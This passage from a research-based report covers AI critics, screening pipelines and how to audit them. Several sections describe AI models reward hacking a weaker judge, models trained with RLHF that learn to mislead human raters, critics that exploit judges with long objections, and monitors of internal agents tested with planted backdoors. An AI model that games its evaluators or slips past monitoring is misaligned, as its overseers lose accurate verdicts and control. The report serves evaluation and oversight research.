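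The two models in each pairing also came from the same developer, so they may have missed some of the same errors. A critic from another company might catch different errors or explain them in ways the judge finds harder to follow.

### Why one critique was enough

Removing all the replies from the debate made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

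This makes sense if the critique helps by giving the judge something to test. Once the judge has run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, further argument about that input adds little. More argument does not help if the judge does not run the test either, and the two unsuccessful pairings did not improve with any number of rounds. A single critique is therefore more efficient than a debate for someone who needs a verdict on one output.

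A critic of this kind will probably do less well on omissions, which AI screeners rarely notice.

### Human judges

All of these judges were AI models. A human judge may tire, lack the time to test a claim, or trust the critic because it sounds expert. In the experiments with people, the form of the help mattered a great deal.

In the fact-checking experiments of Jain and colleagues, the AI assistant's searches and quotations helped raters judge the sentences it was least confident about. Its own verdicts were right on only about 60% of these sentences, fewer than people got right alone, so it did not meet the requirement that a critic be better than the judge. Where its verdict was right, raters who saw the searches and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. Where its verdict was wrong, assisted raters were correct 64.0% of the time and unassisted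 raters 61.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did even better when the assistant was right, at 84% to 86%. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters, even though they had read several warnings that it could be mistaken. Bridgers explains that an overall gain can hide this kind of harm, so researchers need to look separately at the cases the AI gets wrong.

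The condition Elasky and colleagues propose concerns the critic's verdicts, so a weak critic may still be useful as a research assistant. A quotation can help the judge even when the critic draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Jain and colleagues also tried a single round of debate, in which raters saw two complete reports arguing for opposite verdicts. The debate neither helped when the assistant was right nor hurt when it was wrong, and raters may have ignored it. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants deferred less to an AI after reading an argument for each side, but their accuracy did not clearly improve either.

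In a later round, evidence no longer improved people's judgements on the low-confidence sentences, and the version with the assistant's verdict and confidence made those judgements less accurate. These people came from the same pool but had become more practised, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. An operator who tests a critic on new staff should therefore repeat the test once they have experience.

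When several people decide together, a shared critique may also make their opinions less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper and the two groups were different people, so the closer agreement could easily be a coincidence. But a critique draws readers' attention to some problems, and everyone who relies on it may miss the ones it leaves out.

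### AI code review at OpenAI

OpenAI now uses a successor to CriticGPT in everyday work. The successor, a reviewer built into OpenAI's programming system, Codex, comments on proposed code changes before a developer accepts them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer checked every change proposed within OpenAI and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

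CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. The newer reviewer can read the whole project and run programs, which helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. Further training made its comments more selective. The team deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer bad comments, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

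P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm > 0

where the *C* terms are the cost that a correct comment saves, the cost of checking any comment, and the extra cost of a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 5. The comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. If checking takes 40 minutes, the chance has to exceed 69%.

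Checking an AI reviewer's comments can take even experts a long time. In a 2025 talk about the Codex code reviewer, Trębacz described dismissing its comments on her own code, then finding after an hour's investigation that they were right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to assess comments on code they did not maintain.

Within OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. These figures are some evidence of the comments' quality, though a developer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. They don't cover the bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix. This is more relevant evidence, but they give no numbers, and other improvements could have contributed to the decrease.

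The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so the two roles could share weaknesses. On changes written entirely by Codex, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a correction, compared with 53% on changes written by people. In a separate test on bugs that people had already identified, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code, though the bugs may have differed in difficulty. Trębacz and colleagues see no sign so far that the reviewer has become much less effective on Codex's work.

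The reviewer left no comment on 64% of the changes Codex had written, and some developers had begun to treat a lack of comments as proof that the code was safe. Readers make the same inference about unlabelled headlines, but it is riskier here because the team had chosen to let some bugs through.

### What happens when the system learns from approvals

Many AI systems also use the judge's verdicts to choose among several drafts or to train the model that writes them. The system then favours whatever the judge approves, including flawed work the judge cannot tell from sound work.

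*Best-of-n selection* is the simplest case. The AI writes *n* drafts and submits the one that the judge rates highest. Suppose 60% of drafts are sound, 35% have a flaw that the judge can see, and 5% have a flaw that the judge cannot see and look slightly better than the sound ones. The judge approves any draft without a visible flaw. One of the deceptively good drafts will win whenever at least one is present, so the winner is sound with probability

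0.95ⁿ − 0.35ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draft has a hidden flaw, and the second removes the cases in which every draft has a visible flaw.

| Drafts to choose from | Judge approves the winner | Winner is sound | Flawed share of approved winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% | 19% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 36% | 64% |

A little selection helps because it removes drafts with visible flaws, but too much picks out the rare flawed drafts that the judge mistakes for good ones. The operator sees only the approval rate, which keeps rising. A judge who wrongly approved one draft in 20 now approves mostly flawed work, even though neither the judge nor the AI has changed.

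A critic changes these figures by making hidden flaws visible. If it exposed four out of five of them and never faulted a sound draft, only 1% of drafts would still have a hidden flaw. With 20 drafts, 82% of the winners would be sound. But with 100 drafts the share would fall to 37%, so a judge with this critic could choose among about five times as many drafts before the same problem returned.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a similar pattern in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers and a weaker Qwen model judged them. On difficult programming questions, choosing from up to 20 answers raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen answers that were correct. Adding a critique reversed the decline, but giving the answering model more time to think did not.

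The results varied by task. On visual puzzles, choosing by the judge's rating raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. A reply to the critique improved accuracy further on programming questions and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions. The judge also had to give its rating without writing out its reasoning, so a more careful judge might have been harder to fool.

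### Training on human approval

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies the same pressure to the model itself. People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the AI to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Mistakenly approving an output therefore also affects future outputs, because it rewards the AI for that kind of work.

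Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human judges. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave 35 freelancers three minutes to evaluate each answer and 10 students ten minutes to evaluate each program.

Training increased human approval by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the questions and by 14.3 points on the programs, but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. People also became worse at rejecting wrong outputs. In one version of the question task, they approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

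Later work casts doubt on these figures. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the 2024 study's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. The 2024 study is therefore better read as a description of the danger than as an estimate of how large it is in ordinary training.

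### Training with a critic

The most direct evidence on whether a critic helps during training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, using the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The researchers withheld the correct answers from training and used them to measure the results.

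Without a critic, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a model raises its score without doing the intended task better.

In the other version, the same model also learned to act as critic. The answerer's reward was the share *r* of the judge's votes that favoured its answer, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. Accuracy then held steady instead of collapsing.

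| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2-point gain. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, and so would not know when to stop training on the judge's approval.

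Some versions of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct answers, but it was rewarded only for defeating them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to believe, and it soon won almost every time. A limit of at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add a restriction like this.

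The critic in the study by Elasky and colleagues could agree without penalty, whereas a critic with this incentive objects to nearly everything. The judge therefore learns little from the fact that it disagrees and has to examine its objections. This difference may also explain why replies from the answerer were more useful here in some cases. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting the answerer reply when the judge could reason normally. When they stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic won more often with false objections, and a reply from the answerer made the judge's verdicts more reliable.

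Training the critic also seemed to matter. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the answerer worked no better than no critic. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, by contrast, an untrained critic gave nearly all the benefit, and selecting the most damaging critiques added nothing measurable. Choosing among 20 answers tests a critic far less severely than a long training run, which gives a model time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. An operator who tests a critic on ordinary outputs may therefore overestimate how well it will work once a model trains against it.

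OpenAI uses different checks for training and for code review. Trębacz and colleagues want a training check to catch as many errors as possible, even if it raises false alarms, because no developer has to read them. The check can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code lacks. If one checker did both jobs, a model trained to pass its checks might learn habits that made the checker less useful to developers.

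Even an accurate critic may fail to persuade a weak judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the correct answers. A critic trained to label solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. Another, trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its verdict or voted too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. The judge could in principle redo each step of these mathematics problems. That is often impossible for a research plan or a treatment decision, and neither this study nor that of Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps with such judgments.

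## How can an operator tell whether a screened pipeline works?

To evaluate a screened pipeline, an operator needs some evidence that normal operation doesn't produce. If people judge only the outputs that pass the screen, nobody learns whether the rejected ones were flawed. Flawed outputs that the final judge approves may also go unnoticed for months. An operator can get the missing evidence by auditing random samples, planting known flaws and having people judge some unscreened outputs.

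### Verification bias

*Verification bias* is an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when the test's result affects which cases get a definitive check. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Begg and Greenes's 1983 paper on this problem in medical testing, and notes that machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called "selective labels".

In the earlier example, a screen stopped 20 of 100 drafted orders. Suppose the doctor examines the other 80 and correctly finds that 2 are flawed. The operator still cannot calculate the catch rate from the doctor's records, because nobody knows how many of the 20 stopped orders were flawed. The screen caught 20 of 22 flawed orders (91%) if all 20 were flawed, but only 2 of 4 (50%) if 2 were.

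Screens that mark outputs can have the opposite problem, because people may examine the flagged outputs closely and barely look at the rest. Similarly, patients who test positive on a medical test are often more likely to get a definitive test. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out the unchecked patients makes the catch rate look too high.

*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this error. Nurses in Uganda used handheld ultrasound to screen 11,198 schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. All 522 children who screened positive had a full heart scan, as did a random sample of 3,301 of those who screened negative. Among the children who had a full scan, the nurses had caught 98 of 122 cases, or 80.3%.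 But fewer than a third of the children who screened negative had a full scan, so the nurses had probably missed many more cases than the 24 found. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that the nurses had caught 60.0% of all cases.

They could make this correction only because they had checked some of the negatives. In the large newborn screening studies reviewed in *Congenital cytomegalovirus screening by dried blood spot*, only infants who screened positive routinely had the confirmatory test, so the researchers could not directly calculate what share of infected infants the screening caught.

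### Auditing random samples

To audit a blocking screen, the operator has to store the rejected outputs and draw some at random. Experts should judge these alongside outputs that passed, without knowing which outputs the screen rejected. In the Ugandan study, at least two members of an expert panel read each full scan without knowing the nurses' result, and a third settled disagreements.

If an operator audits a random sample of 300 rejected outputs and finds that none were sound, the share of all rejections that were sound is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the share were 1%, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. For other large samples with no sound outputs, the upper limit on the share is about 3 divided by the number audited.

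Even 1% can be a serious loss if a screen rejects far more than it passes, as the filters for AI-written Community Notes do.

Estimating the catch rate requires auditing the passed outputs too. Suppose a screen stops 2,000 of 10,000 outputs, and auditors examine 400 rejected and 400 passed ones. They find 160 flawed outputs among the rejected ones and 10 among the passed ones. Scaled up, this suggests that the screen stopped 800 flawed outputs and missed 200, a catch rate of 80%. But with only 10 flawed outputs found in the passed sample, the true share of passed outputs that are flawed could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 4.5%, which puts the catch rate between 69% and 89%. Auditing more of the passed outputs would narrow this range the most.

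Auditors should also record how serious each flaw is. Most of the cases the Ugandan nurses missed were at an early stage, and none were advanced, which makes a 60% catch rate less worrying than it sounds.

Some flaws are discovered only later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track randomly selected AI outputs over time and record how people reviewed each one, what defects appeared and how long it took to discover them. This would help reveal flaws that both the reviewers and the auditors missed.

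### Planting known flaws

Audits are slow when flaws are rare, because most of the sample is sound. Operators can instead plant flaws and count how many each stage catches. Flaws planted before the screen test the screener. A good screener lets few of these through, so the operator has to plant more after the screen to test the person who makes the final decision.

The second set should contain only flaws that the screen missed. Suppose the screen catches 80% of planted flaws, and the judge catches only 25% of the rest because they are hard to see. Then 15% of flaws survive (20% × 75%). If the operator had tested the judge on a mix of easy and hard flaws, the judge might have caught 60%, and the operator would have predicted that only 8% survive (20% × 40%).

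*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this kind of test for the work of AI companies' internal agents. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo Research has already tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but the paper reports finding no published test of the people who review what those monitors miss or flag. At Anthropic, one monitoring layer flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

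The paper also recommends measuring how long people take to respond. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. This would count as a success in a test that measures only whether someone noticed the problem.

Planted flaws have to be real and recognisable. Dong and colleagues planted 34 errors in an AI's scores for teaching videos, then discarded 8 of them. One reason for discarding an error was that the experts did not clearly agree on the right score.

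The test also needs unaltered outputs to measure false rejections. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak's test did not measure false positives, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have scored well. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

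Reviewers may also try harder when they suspect they are being tested, so tests with planted flaws are more likely to overstate the catch rate in ordinary work than to understate it.

### Letting some outputs skip the screen

An operator also needs to know what the judge would have done without the screen. In Bernstein and colleagues' simulation of AI triage for mammograms, triage at the higher cut-off would miss 141 cancers that radiologists had found in ordinary practice, but it would spare 5,803 women without cancer from a recall. The hospital could not calculate either number without the radiologists' own readings.

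To collect this evidence in a live pipeline, the operator can randomly select a small share of outputs, run the screen on them and hide its verdicts from the judge. The judge should know to treat these outputs as unscreened, because someone who believes a screen has checked an output may review it less carefully. The operator can reveal the screen's verdict after the judge decides, so that nobody loses the screen's protection.

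### The four comparisons

A trial of a screened pipeline should compare the AI alone, the screen alone, the judge alone and the full pipeline. "AI alone" means accepting every output, and "screen alone" means accepting every output that passes the screen. "Judge alone" means that a person reviews the outputs without a screen. (If the organisation is deciding whether to use AI at all, it also needs results from people who do the task without AI.)

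The table applies the catch rates from the earlier break-even example to 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed. The screen catches 30% of flaws. The judge catches 60% when working alone and 30% of those that pass the screen. Each stage now also rejects 5% of the sound outputs it receives.

| Arrangement | Flawed outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 0 |
| Screen alone | 70 | 45 |
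| Judge alone | 40 | 45 |
| Full pipeline | 49 | 88 |

The judge does better on both counts without the screen. An operator who compared the pipeline only with the AI alone would miss this and see only that the pipeline halves the number of accepted flaws. In another pipeline, a comparison with the screen alone might show that the judge adds nothing.

Once experts have identified which stored outputs are flawed, the operator can use those outputs to calculate the results for the AI and the screen. Testing the other two arrangements requires people to make decisions under realistic conditions, with outputs and judges assigned at random.

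### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

An operator running a trial should also consider designs without a screening step before the person's judgment. In the main alternative, a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, so the AI cannot influence the person's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. *The hybrid confirmation tree* introduced a formal analysis of this design.

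Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for its accuracy. If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is:

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the result is 64% + 12.8% + 12.8% = 89.6%. The first person and the AI disagree in 32% of cases, so the design needs an average of 1.32 human judgements per case.

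A majority vote of three such people would be equally accurate but would need an average of 2.32 judgements, even if the third person voted only to break ties. In the six datasets analysed in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the design needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote. The advantage in accuracy shrinks when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Berger and colleagues compared the tie-breaker design with ordinary AI advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Their ten datasets contain over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The tie-breaker design was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI advice that included an explanation.

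Much of the gain came from avoiding people's reluctance to change their minds. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, however, independent tie-breakers did worse. They rejected its advice only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had disagreed with it, because cases that are difficult for the AI are often difficult for people too.

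Overall, the design was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of these cases. If those effects stayed the same but the AI were right less than about 53% of the time, ordinary AI advice would be more accurate.

The design also needs a second person to break ties, who had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. An organisation could reserve its best experts for this role. The first person's accuracy improved most with a strong tie-breaker, but with a weak one the design did slightly worse than AI advice.

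The design suits decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether to biopsy a mole. It is harder to apply to a long clinical note, since two people could write equally good notes that differ in many places. The first person also has to do the whole task, so the AI does not save that person any time. Berger and colleagues did not compare the design with a screened pipeline, so it is unclear which would be more accurate.

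### Why simulations can mislead

The results for the tie-breaker design come from a simulation in which Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given without AI. In a real system, the first person might relax, knowing that an AI will check the answer. The tie-breaker would know that the case had caused a disagreement, and might look harder or guess which answer came from the AI.

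Simulations of selective prediction similarly assume that when the AI withholds its answer, people perform as they would unaided. The experiments described earlier contradict this. In the study by Bondi and colleagues, a message that the AI had deferred made people more accurate, so a simulation based on unaided answers would have underestimated their accuracy. In the clinician study by Jabbour and colleagues, a similar message led to more missed treatments.

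The result can depend mostly on assumptions about how people behave. Bernstein and colleagues assumed that, in the scans the AI did not clear, radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed. Under that assumption, the AI could clear 36% of all scans without any rise in missed cancers. That share would be about 21% if radiologists found only 10% of those cancers, and 53% if they found 70%. The researchers recommend a study in which radiologists read scans both without AI and with it at several cut-offs.

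Operators can still use simulation to discard poor designs with little effort. Before relying on the design that performs best in simulation, they should test it on people who see the actual interface, including any message about withheld outputs.

### Do planted items keep reviewers alert?

Planting flaws to measure performance may also improve it. Airports use *threat image projection*, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards that the threat was fictional. This makes threats less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the technique also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack.

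Ordinary feedback exposes some mistakes more readily than others. *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, points out that someone who rejects a genuine ID may find out when the owner produces other proof, while someone who accepts a fake may never learn of it. A doctor who approves a flawed order may also never hear about the mistake, especially if the patient isn't obviously harmed.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted items in four experiments in which students searched displays of letters for rare targets. In the fourth experiment, students looked for a T or an O in 150 displays, 30 of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

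The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the fourth experiment, one of the two letters appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Students found more of the real targets that matched that letter (78.9%, up from 70.5%), but did not improve significantly on the other. In an earlier experiment, students who saw only one letter in the planted displays did not improve on the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted items drew attention to similar shapes rather than making people search more of the display. An operator who planted only wrong doses might therefore make doctors better at spotting wrong doses, but no better at spotting missing allergies.

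Students improved whether or not they received feedback on the planted items, probably because targets seemed more common. But without feedback, they improved only on the letter that appeared in most of the planted displays, while those who received feedback also improved slightly on the other letter. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, since a planted item that someone overlooks cannot make targets seem more common unless they are told they missed it.

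Other kinds of feedback may not help much. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, showed people which areas of an image they had already searched, but this did not help them find more targets.

These experiments used many planted items. In the fourth experiment, the planted items increased the number of displays by a third and raised the share with a target from 20% to 40%. If only 1% of the outputs reaching a judge were flawed, raising the flawed share to 40% would take about 65 planted flaws for every 100 real outputs. Fewer planted flaws might also help, but these experiments did not test that. Reviewing AI drafts also differs from searching for letters, because a flaw may depend on something elsewhere in the patient's record.
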